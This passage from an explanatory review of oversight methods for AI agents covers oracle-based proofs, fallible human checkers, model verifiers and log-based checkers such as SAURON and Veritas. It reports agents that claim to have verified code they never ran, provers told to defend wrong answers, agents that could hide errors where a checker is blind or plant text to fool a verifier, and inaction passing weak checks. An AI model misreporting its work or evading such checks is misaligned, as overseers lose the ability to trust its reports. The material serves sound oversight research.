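The median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size, so a dishonest prover would have to falsify almost a third of the answers. The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, with little variation between sizes, to keep the soundness error to at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. This error figure comes from the proof because the rate is too small to measure by running the protocol.

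The number of queries, t, depends heavily on ε. Guan and colleagues used the smallest t for which (1 − ε)^t is at most 2^−41. This gives 213 queries when ε is 1/8 and 2,828 when ε is 0.01.

Verification saved time only on much larger circuits. With 256 oracle gates, it took about 7,000 times as long as running the circuit directly. It became faster at about seven million gates, and at 67 million it took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 15.5 for the direct run. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the direct run.

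These timings understate the benefit when the oracle is slow. The classifier's answers were already in a table, where each lookup took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person needed ten seconds for each answer, 76 checks would take about 13 minutes, while even the smallest circuit would take 43 minutes to run directly.

A bigger limitation is that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task. Guan and colleagues point out that it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many selections itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than find the majority, or uses them to choose further questions, which these circuits didn't do. The experiment also assumed that saving and restoring the state took no time, but copying the state of a large model does take time.

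### Agents that keep working

An agent may work for days and act on intermediate results, so a proof given only at the end may come too late. Goldwasser and Kalai extend *incrementally verifiable computation* to programs that consult an oracle. The prover maintains a short proof that its current state is correct and updates the proof after each step, without keeping or repeating the earlier work. For robust computations, checking the proof takes on the order of λ/ε oracle queries, where λ is a security parameter, typically around 128.

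The prover sends this proof without any back-and-forth, so the verifier must choose its checks before seeing the record. A secret key, generated at the start, hides which answers the verifier will check. The prover can update the proof without this key. If it had the key, it could limit its false answers to those the verifier won't check.

Goldwasser and Kalai show that robustness alone isn't enough to make such a proof publicly checkable. They consider a deterministic public verifier with short public parameters that makes far fewer queries than the computation does. A cheating prover can fool it even when the computation just takes the majority of Q answers.

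Robustness also has to hold for every state the proof certifies. Suppose an agent keeps count of the damaged kettles. Its final verdict that most are damaged might still be correct despite thousands of wrong answers, but a single wrong answer makes the running count wrong, so the guarantee could cover the verdict but not the count.

Their other construction does not need robustness because the oracle signs its answers. The login system would attach a digital signature to each record, and the agent would prove that every record it used had a valid signature. Anyone could check this proof without a secret key or another query to the login system. The agent that claimed 10,000 identity checks could no longer invent the missing one.

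For logs and databases, this seems more practical than making every computation robust, but it requires the source to sign each answer when it supplies it. A signature shows only where an answer came from, so a mistaken record with a valid signature would still pass.

Signatures may also help keep records confidential. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that no protocol of this type can hide the evidence for a claim from the verifier when the oracle is a random function. Goldwasser and Kalai report that Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız achieve this secrecy with signed oracles. In principle, a shop could then prove that a refund was correct without showing the customer's records.

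### Which arguments are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much. They suggest that many other tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority. It is still unclear how to formalise this and which realistic tasks are robust to begin with.

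Asking more people doesn't reduce the number of checks when every step is necessary. Suppose the shop puts each of the four refund questions to 25 people, who all agree. To change the outcome, the agent has to falsify 13 of the 100 answers, all to the same question. That makes ε 0.12, so 2/ε is about 17 checks, compared with only four if the shop asked each question once.

With T necessary steps, ε is about 1/(2T) no matter how many people answer each question, so the verifier needs about 4T checks. The extra answers protect against mistaken inspectors, but the verifier would do less work by checking every step once.

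Robust arguments, like the stable ones in prover-estimator debate, have more evidence than they need. An argument for a refund is not robust if it depends on whether a kettle has a crack. An investigation is not robust either if one early answer determines where to look next. If the agent names the wrong supplier, it can answer every later question about that supplier truthfully, and only one answer is false under the formal definition.

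When a long justification depends on one decisive fact, the verifier may need either a second model to point out that fact or a source that signs its answers.

The verifier also needs a lower bound on ε to decide how many checks to make. Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly because they had all the answers. For a simple majority, the agent's claimed margin gives a bound. For more complicated computations, a bound may be hard to find. These protocols also assume that the verifier has the instructions the agent was supposed to follow, which may not exist if the agent devised its own line of reasoning.

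Finally, the protocols assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and they reject after a single mismatch. If an inspector changes her mind about 2% of kettles on a second look, independently each time, an honest prover will pass all 76 checks only about 22% of the time.

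## A human checker who sometimes errs

An inspector who changes her mind about a kettle is a fallible checker. Debate avoids this problem by defining correctness as the raters' answers. But when the facts are in fixed records, the checker can be wrong about them, and a guarantee has to allow for that. Zhang and colleagues work out such a guarantee for their conference schedule, which a model claims has no conflicts.

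"No conflicts" means every session is at a time when its speakers and room are recorded as available, and no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. In each round, the organiser randomly picks one of the J requirements on her list, asks the model for the relevant records, and compares its answer with the originals.

Suppose Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these sessions don't overlap and compares the times correctly, they will find the conflict, however the model describes it. One failed check is enough for the organiser to end the review and reject the schedule.

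### What can go wrong in a round

The model may give an inadequate response, such as citing the keynote but leaving out the panel. Or the response may be fine and the organiser may carry out the check wrongly, for example by reading 10:15 as 10:45. The guarantee uses three numbers:

- a is the lowest probability that an honest model's response is good enough to pass a correct check when the schedule is sound.
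- c is the lowest probability that the organiser carries out the check correctly.
- q is the highest probability that a false schedule passes a correctly executed check. Here it is 1 − 1/J.

A false schedule fails a round whenever the draw hits a violated requirement and the organiser checks it correctly, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). So it passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q),

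and it passes n rounds with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]^n. This assumes the worst case, in which every botched check passes. It requires no honesty from the model.

The organiser accepts a sound schedule with probability at least (ac)^n, so the risk of wrongly rejecting it is at most 1 − (ac)^n. This bound instead assumes that every botched check leads to rejection.

She can also keep a running score instead of fixing n in advance. The score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)). She accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of wrong acceptance she will tolerate. If the schedule is false, the score can't grow on average, whatever the model does. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. Questions that only help her understand the schedule don't change the score.

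### One conflict among 20 requirements

With J = 20 and one violated requirement, a perfect checker passes the false schedule with probability 0.95 per round, so 59 rounds bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. If the organiser errs at most 1% of the time, the probability of passing it is at most 0.9505 per round, and she needs 60 rounds. If she errs at most 5% of the time, the bound is 0.9525 and she needs 62 rounds.

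A cruder calculation adds the checker's error rate to the pass rate. With a 1% error rate, the total is 0.96 per round, and she needs 74 rounds. With a 5% error rate, the total is 1, so passing any number of rounds proves nothing.

The two calculations differ because they assume different knowledge of the organiser. The theorem requires c to hold for every requirement she might draw, whatever happened earlier in the review. An organiser who errs in 5% of checks on average could make all her mistakes on one requirement in 20, which might be the violated one. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is not evidence for the bound they need. People have usually measured only an average, so the cruder figures are safer to use.

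| Organiser's error rate | Highest chance that the false schedule passes a round | Rounds needed | Lowest chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 59 | 100% |
| At most 1% on every requirement | 0.9505 | 60 | 55% |
| 1% on average across requirements | 0.96 | 74 | 48% |
| At most 5% on every requirement | 0.9525 | 62 | 4% |
| 5% on average across requirements | 1 | No number is enough | Not applicable |

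The last column assumes that the model always responds adequately, but over 60 rounds the organiser still has 60 chances to see a conflict that isn't there. At a 1% error rate, she might reject almost half of all sound schedules. To keep both risks below 5%, she and the model together could fail in at most about one round in 1,150. The real figures may be better, because a sound requirement can still pass when she botches the check. If half of the botched checks pass, she accepts about 74% of sound schedules after 60 rounds.

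With only 20 requirements, she would do better to check each one once. At a 1% error rate on each requirement, she would miss the conflict at most 1% of the time and accept a sound schedule at least 82% of the time. Most people would also check again before rejecting a schedule, which the protocol doesn't allow. If she counts a conflict only when she finds it twice, and her errors are independent, she misses a real one about 2% of the time and accepts 99.8% of sound schedules.

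Random checks do even worse on a longer list. Zhang and colleagues describe a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements, one for each session's availability and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the organiser is 90% reliable and the chance of wrongly accepting a schedule is limited to 5%, the schedule has to pass 332 random checks. If she spends four rounds in five following up her own suspicions, the total rises to 1,663 rounds, because only the random checks count towards the guarantee.

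Repeated checks work much better when each one has a large chance of exposing an error. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a random list t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less arithmetic than computing the whole product. A wrong C passes this check at most half the time. In the paper's example, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact test, but the example assumes a person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, leaving a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product.

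That comparison depends on made-up reliability figures. Halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication cuts its risk of error to 3.4% and removes the advantage. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do such checks as reliably as the examples assume.

The 5% limit also applies only to a single fixed schedule. If the model revises the schedule after a rejection, the new review has its own risk of up to 5%. An agent that submitted 14 faulty schedules in a row, each with the full 5% risk, would have a better than even chance of getting at least one accepted.

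### Mistakes that come back every round

Repeating the check reduces the effect of random slips, such as misreading a number, but not of a misconception that the checker brings to every round. For example, if the organiser believes that speakers may leave during the last 15 minutes of a keynote, she will pass Lee's overlap every time she draws it. For that requirement, c is zero and the bound per round is 1, so no number of rounds will help. A model that has information about her belief can put the conflict where she will pass it.

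*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) makes the same distinction for debate. A procedure can correct for random errors by repeating questions enough times, but avoiding systematic errors requires asking different questions. The post suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which. The opposing debater may then overwrite up to that fraction of the human answers, choosing which ones to change. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win only with an argument that, much like a robust computation, still holds after these changes.

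It is hard to decide which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might steer the discussion towards that 1%. The schedule protocol partly avoids this because the organiser draws from a complete list, so the model can't choose the questions, though it can still choose where to hide the conflict.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody has the right answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers. The organiser's reliability is easier to measure, since someone could plant known conflicts of each kind in test schedules and count how many she catches.

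Shared blind spots also limit what extra checkers can add. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about as much as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with correlation ρ, gives the same figure. By that formula, any number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

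Those judges were models, and people may share more or fewer errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that human biases can also cause systematic errors. They reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols seemed to help people check a model's output. The evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

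### When the checker is another model

A checker who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim can also repeat the same mistake in every round. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested how well one language model can question another without records to consult. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest, and usually has up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The remaining answers could go to a stronger model or a person.

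The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The figures below come from a later analysis of the runs by Zhang and colleagues. "The rest" includes rejected answers and answers that the prover changed.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Correct among accepted answers | Correct among the rest | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
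|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% of 108 | 51.1% of 90 | +42.4 (31.0 to 53.5) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% of 85 | 62.8% of 113 | +34.8 (25.5 to 44.3) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% of 112 | 90.7% of 86 | +6.6 (−0.1 to 13.7) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% of 158 | 22.3% of 355 | −7.1 (−13.9 to 0.1) |
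| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% of 268 | 31.0% of 245 | +27.9 (19.6 to 36.3) |

For the first pair, the main text of *Trust but Verify* gives 84.2% among accepted answers and 52.2% among the rest, apparently from a different run in which Haiku accepted more answers. The gap is large in both sets of figures. The Gemini pair's small gap is harder to interpret because the prover started with only eight wrong answers, so the verifier had few to catch.

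On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance stopped being useful. It accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25.0% of its right ones. The interval for the gap just includes zero, so accepted answers may not have been worse than the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the better result for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although that pair also had a stronger prover. Even there, the verifier accepted 36.9% of the wrong initial answers. Newer models may do better on these questions but have the same problem on harder ones.

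Persistent questioning may help when the verifier has enough knowledge to produce good questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover on GPQA, replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier widened the gap from 6.6 to 17.3 points and raised the average number of rounds from 1.9 to 14.3. But the GPT-5.5-pro setup also allowed up to six attempts per question, so the stronger verifier may not explain the whole increase.

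A simpler method did about as well on GPQA. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the basic version of the dialogue.

The original experiments assumed that the prover was defending its honest best answer. Zhang and colleagues added a test in which Sonnet knew the right answer to each GPQA question but was told to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, a higher rate than in either test, perhaps because Sonnet makes honest mistakes on harder questions. These two scripted strategies don't show how often a prover trained to deceive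 could succeed, so their acceptance rates can't be used as q in the theorem.

Computing the gap requires knowing which answers were correct, so Sedoc and colleagues are wrong to describe its collapse as a warning sign that needs no answer key. Someone would have to test the verifier on questions of the same kind and difficulty, with known answers, before relying on its verdicts.

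## Checking an agent's account against logs and system records

When Haiku questioned Sonnet, it could check the answers only against its own knowledge. An agent that uses tools leaves more evidence, because the software running it can log every call and the systems it uses keep their own records.

The agent's *report* is what it tells the user. The *trace* is the log of the run, with every message, tool call and result in order. The *state* is what the databases and files contain after the agent stops. In the refund case, the report might be "refund issued", the trace would include a call to the payment system, and the state would include the shop's payment ledger.

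The agent's account, the trace of its tool calls and the system's records can disagree in several ways. The agent may report sending an email when the trace contains no such call. The payment system may return "success" without recording the payment, so the trace looks right but the ledger is wrong. The ledger may also be right even though the agent skipped the identity check, because the ledger can't show whether the check was done.

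The trace includes the agent's own messages, and the state includes any files it wrote, so neither is entirely outside evidence. If the agent writes "identity confirmed" in a message or a file, that line is still the agent's own claim.

A trace may also contain little evidence about the result. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, replayed 45 recorded sequences of router commands on fresh copies of small test networks. The network ended up as the operator wanted in 32 cases but not in the other 13. A baseline given only the commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45 as successful, because a router can accept a command without the new route reaching its neighbours. The researchers' system, EvidenceNet, queried the routers after the changes and accepted exactly the 32 successes. The baseline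 was very cautious, and a less strict check of the same records would presumably have accepted some of the failures.

### One claim, one source

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a verifier that checks both the trace and the state. It grades a run against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The run contains 51 events, and the rubric has 30 criteria. One criterion is that the Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data.

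SAURON handles that criterion as follows:

1. A language model called the investigator searches the trace and the state, using queries that return a limited amount of text. It breaks the criterion into single claims: the saved report gives $1,147, and the account lookup returned $1,832.48.
2. The investigator labels each claim with a type of evidence and a source location, such as a path in the database or the number of an event in the trace.
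3. A separate component retrieves whatever is at that location. If it can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim.
4. If the claim is exact, the component tests it mechanically, for example by comparing two values or the order of two events.
5. Any other claim goes to a fresh model call that sees only the claim and the retrieved passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports it.
6. The investigator proposes a verdict. SAURON accepts it only if the verified claims support it, and saves a receipt listing those claims and their locations.

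The two totals differ, so the criterion is unmet. Anyone who doubts the verdict can use the receipt to look up both numbers. The model in the fifth step doesn't receive the investigator's reasoning, which should make it less likely to repeat the investigator's mistakes. When SAURON rejects a claim, it returns a reason, and the investigator can revise the claim or look for better evidence.

Criteria with words like "all" or "every" need evidence that covers every item. For example, if the report must list every subscription and there are twelve, evidence about ten is not enough. When the investigator handles eight or more criteria together, another model call checks whether the verified claims cover the whole set.

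### Showing that something did not happen

One logged call is enough to prove that an agent used a tool, but proving that it never did means checking every call. An empty search result is weak evidence, because the investigator may have searched for the wrong word or seen only part of the log. SAURON therefore doesn't accept an empty search as proof. The investigator has to name the tool, and the component that checks claims then goes through all recorded tool calls to confirm that none used it.

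If the email tool is missing from the log, that shows only that the agent didn't call that tool. The agent may still have sent a message through another one. To check a broader claim, such as that the agent never misused customer data, a model has to read and interpret the relevant parts of the trace.

The search also can't show whether an action happened if the log doesn't capture it. A missing entry is strong evidence that nobody did an identity check if the login system records every check, but only weak evidence that nobody inspected the kettle if the returns desk records inspections occasionally. SAURON has no third verdict for such cases, so it marks the criterion unmet and notes that the evidence was missing.

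### How well SAURON works

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. Two people graded the runs on a total of 2,586 criteria, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. The F1 score combines the share of flagged criteria that were unmet with the share of unmet criteria that the verifier flagged.

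A second test used 637 pairs of runs. The researchers planted a fault in one run of each pair, for instance by deleting a tool call or changing a database value, and left the other clean. The table shows the results when every verifier used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Evidence besides the agent's reply | F1 on unmet criteria | Faulty versions judged correctly | Clean versions judged wrongly |
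|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with the full trace | State and trace | Not tested | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the full trace | Trace | Not tested | 84% | 13% |

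Gandalf did well on the first test without seeing the trace, partly because most criteria concerned the outcome. When a criterion concerned the agent's actions, Gandalf could often make a good guess from the final state or the reply. It did little better than chance on the planted faults, many of which were visible only in the trace.

Gandalf and Autorubric did better when given the trace, but they still missed contradictions between sources. When the researchers removed a value that a tool had reported saving, both flagged the clean version more often than the faulty one. SAURON judged all of these clean and faulty pairs correctly.

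The 97% figure probably overstates how well SAURON would find unknown problems. Each planted fault came with a criterion about that specific behavior, so the verifier was told what to look for. Testing on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces from real agent runs, is closer to an open search. Annotators had marked 841 errors in these traces and sorted them into 21 categories. The verifiers had no access to the final state.

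| Traces | Measure | SAURON | Gandalf | TRAIL's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 general-assistant runs | Error locations found | 73% | 53% | 55% |
| 117 general-assistant runs | Location and category both right | 44% | 25% | 22% |
| 31 software runs | Error locations found | 43% | 24% | 21% |
| 31 software runs | Location and category both right | 10% | 6% | 4% |

These percentages are averages per trace and don't penalise false alarms. SAURON also led on a category score that does, but it cost about twice as much as the others. Despite its clear lead, it found fewer than half of the error locations in the software runs and rarely identified both the location and the kind of error.

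Most of SAURON's advantage seems to come from reading the trace. In a smaller test of 860 decisions, removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while accepting claims without checking them lowered it by 0.03. Sending exact claims to the model instead of testing them mechanically made no measurable difference, but the test had few such claims.

SAURON disagreed with the human graders on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 62 of those cases, the disagreement was about how to interpret the criterion, which even a perfect log can't resolve. For example, one criterion asked for a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent had written "May 22", which the graders accepted and SAURON did not.

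An agent could also mislead the model that checks claims by planting text in a file or message. The simulated cheating in the fault test doesn't fully address this risk, because no agent in the experiment had been trained to fool SAURON.

### When the dialogue and the database disagree

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent to write a program, called a verifier, for each task before anyone has attempted it. For customer-service tasks, the verifier receives the dialogue, including the tested agent's tool calls, and copies of the database from before and after the run.

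In one banking task, a customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent must verify her identity, check her transactions, tell her that she qualifies and leave her application for another card in the database. The researchers took a correct run and removed the call that logs the identity check, along with its result. They left the dialogue unchanged, so the agent still asks for her date of birth and she gives it. But the database no longer contains a record of the check, and the benchmark's official verifier rejects the run.

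OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, wrote a verifier that accepted either a new verification record in the database or a dialogue in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer supplied them. This verifier passed the altered run. Veritas, which is OpenCode with extra instructions and a library of rules, wrote a verifier that required the database record, and that verifier rejected the run.

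In Veritas, if comparing the database before and after the agent acts can settle a requirement, the verifier must rely on that comparison, even when the dialogue contradicts it. The verifier uses the dialogue and tool calls only for requirements that the comparison can't settle, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

The rule works well here because making the record was part of the agent's job. Also, a customer can recite a date of birth without anyone comparing it with the one on file. But if the agent had done the check and a logging fault had lost the record, the rule would mark an honest run as a failure.

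State evidence is also weak when the right outcome is to change nothing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined the official verifiers for 146 airline and banking tasks. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct run leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. In 23 of those, the verifier checks nothing else, so the agent gets full marks. The verifier has to check the trace to distinguish a proper refusal from inaction.

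Records of past actions also don't show what the rules allow. In one airline task, a silver member booking a basic-economy ticket was entitled to one free bag. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to write a verifier without seeing the airline's policy. It found that no existing basic-economy booking included a bag, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a verifier that rejected a correct booking. With Veritas's additions, it found a rule from another task that gave silver members two bags in ordinary economy, and correctly guessed that basic economy allowed one fewer.

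### How well Veritas works

To score the verifiers, the researchers compared their verdicts with the official ones on attempts whose official verdicts they had checked. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the verdicts agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both verifiers pass half of the attempts, p_e is 0.5, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. In the scores below, a missing verdict counts as wrong. All the coding agents used GLM-5.2.

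| Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents | Plain OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.787 | 0.726 | 0.563 |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.678 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.336 |
| Scientific computing (TB-Science) | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but some of the leads are small. On the customer-service tasks, it beat plain Claude Code by 0.061, which is less than the 0.083 difference between two runs of plain Claude Code. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent beat Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

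The results also don't show that the rule about state evidence explains the improvement. Removing the set of instructions that contains the rule lowered the customer-service score from 0.787 to 0.726, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing the general advice on writing verifiers lowered the score to 0.250. Under that advice, for example, the coding agent should use the loosest comparison that still separates right answers from wrong ones.

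These verifiers err mainly on completeness rather than soundness. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of runs in which the agent had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. An agent trained against them would often receive no reward for completing a task correctly.

### Records from the wrong place or time

A genuine record can still be the wrong evidence if it comes from a different router or dates from before the last change. EvidenceNet therefore requires a list, written in advance, of the observations that would show a network change has worked. For each observation, the list specifies the router to query, the exact command, and the result that counts as success. A trusted program collects the observations and records their source and time. Any later configuration command makes all the observations stale.

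Zhang, Huang and Qiu tested this with 27 dossiers of evidence. Each contained output that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for another record, or was out of date. A baseline that judged only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet rejected them all, with or without a language model.

They then looked for problems that the fixed checks would miss but a model might notice. They started with six clean dossiers and made four altered versions of each, for a total of 24. Each altered dossier had one visible defect:

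- an outdated snapshot;
- output from a command that wasn't on the list;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device.

Two model verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every dossier three times without knowing which ones had been altered. Both accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time, so a majority vote would not have helped.

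Both verifiers were small models, and a stronger one might have caught some of the defects. SAURON's model check was also an easier task, since it compared one claim with one passage at a time, while these verifiers assessed whole dossiers. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most.

Before running the test, the researchers had also written a rule-based checker for the four defects. It accepted all six clean dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the same team chose the defects and wrote the rules. Still, a few lines of fixed logic caught problems that two language models missed. The checker would not detect any other kind of defect until somebody noticed it and wrote a rule for it.

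EvidenceNet also assumes that routers report their own state accurately. A compromised router could return false output for the right command at the right time and pass every check. And if the operator leaves a requirement off the list, the system won't check it.

### Which decisions a person should check

Someone still has to decide which actions to check. Most actions in a long run are routine, but a few may change the result in ways the user would object to, and random spot checks would probably miss them.

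Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether models can find such decisions in software work and point to the evidence for them. It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a task document. The model has to find behavior in the code that the document no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.
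- *SilentSwap* changes five documented behaviors in a program without causing any existing test to fail. One change replaces exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The model sees only what happened before the objection.

They also propose organising the evidence in an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program with fixed rules divides the trace into small units and groups them by what the user asked, what the agent did and how it responded. For code, it groups conditions, operations and results instead. It then links related groups and presents them to the model with references to the original text. The model, rather than the graph, determines what matters.

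On FeedbackTrace, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions when they read the raw trace, and in 37–61% when they used the graph. Every model did better with the graph, but even the best ones missed the evidence in almost four sessions out of ten. The test covers only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, and decisions that nobody noticed may be harder to find.

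Long traces made the task harder. Across three of the models, the average success rate on FeedbackTrace fell from 67% for the shortest third of the inputs to 42% for the longest third. With the graph, the average for the longest third rose to about 53%.

On SilentSwap, the graph raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.464 to 0.671, but the model's score for explaining the change stayed at 0.598. A person who sees the right lines of code with a wrong explanation may still approve the change.

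Sun and colleagues also added the graph and a set of review instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested it on five research tasks based on problems that others had reported. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the additions, and in none without them. In one task, Codex with the additions found that an apparent improvement came from training on validation data, and kept the original model. Five selected cases can't show how often the review would miss a problem or raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

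In another task, Codex's tests of a connection to an outside service all passed, but the records showed that the tests had only reused a saved response. Codex therefore told the user that it had not verified the live connection. Testing that connection would require sending a real request.

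## Testing an agent's claims by running code

A real request to the outside service would have given Codex evidence that was not in any log. Running code can provide such evidence for many other claims. The program serves as the oracle, with the verifier giving it an input and observing the result.

Agents already test their own code, but their tests often miss mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents submitted work once it passed their own tests, even if it then failed hidden ones. Models that reviewed finished code were right about its correctness only 53% of the time. Telling agents only that a request had failed, and giving them one attempt to repair it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Mistakes tend to remain without such messages. Wang, Wu and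 colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found that agents did not notice the earlier error in about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one.

Some agents also claim that code works when they never ran it. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes coding agents that built other agents and then reported on their work. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the builder claimed that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had tested. A verifier therefore has to run the delivered files itself and check them against requirements that the agent didn't write.

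### From claims to evidence

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests an agent's claims by running code after the agent's run has finished. Six language-model roles propose, run and review the checks, but an ordinary program with fixed rules decides the verdict.

1. The first model rewrites the run as a graph of claims, showing which depend on which. It does so before any check, so the results can't influence the list.
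2. The second turns each claim into *obligations*, which are conditions the system can check. For the final result, it sees only the task and the starting state. The agent therefore can't swap the user's goal for an easier one, such as "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic looks for a situation in which every obligation holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but an obligation fails. If an objection survives four rounds, the claim stays unverified.
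4. One model proposes a procedure for each obligation, such as a test or a calculation, and another runs it in a copy of the agent's environment.
5. A reviewer decides whether the outcome settles the obligation, and may order another run.
6. The program combines the outcomes into a verdict and saves it with the evidence, so that anyone can repeat the checks.

The result is *verified* if conclusive checks support every obligation, and *supported* if some evidence is weaker, such as a careful reading of the code. It is *partial* if every completed check succeeded but at least one was impossible to run. It is *unverified* if there was a crash or timeout, or if the evidence comes only from the log. It is *refuted* only if a conclusive check shows that it breaks a requirement. Partial and unverified both count as undetermined verdicts.

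A false step in the agent's argument doesn't refute the result, because the final obligations come from the task.

Writing an obligation doesn't guarantee that anyone can check it. *VerifierBench* (2026) compares two programs that coding agents wrote to check an exchange. Claude Code first carried out the correct exchange in the test environment and saved the resulting state. Claude Code's program accepted all nine correct runs and rejected all eight wrong ones. The other program had no usable expected state to compare with and rejected all nine correct runs.

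### Choosing between five attempts

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested their system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 command-line tasks. They replayed the recorded commands to rebuild the files each run had left behind. The verifier then ranked the five runs for each task, and succeeded if its top-ranked run had passed the benchmark. All five runs had passed in 50 tasks and all five had failed in three, so only the other 36 tasks tested the verifier.

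The comparison system comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). It uses a language model to score recorded runs in pairs, without running anything.

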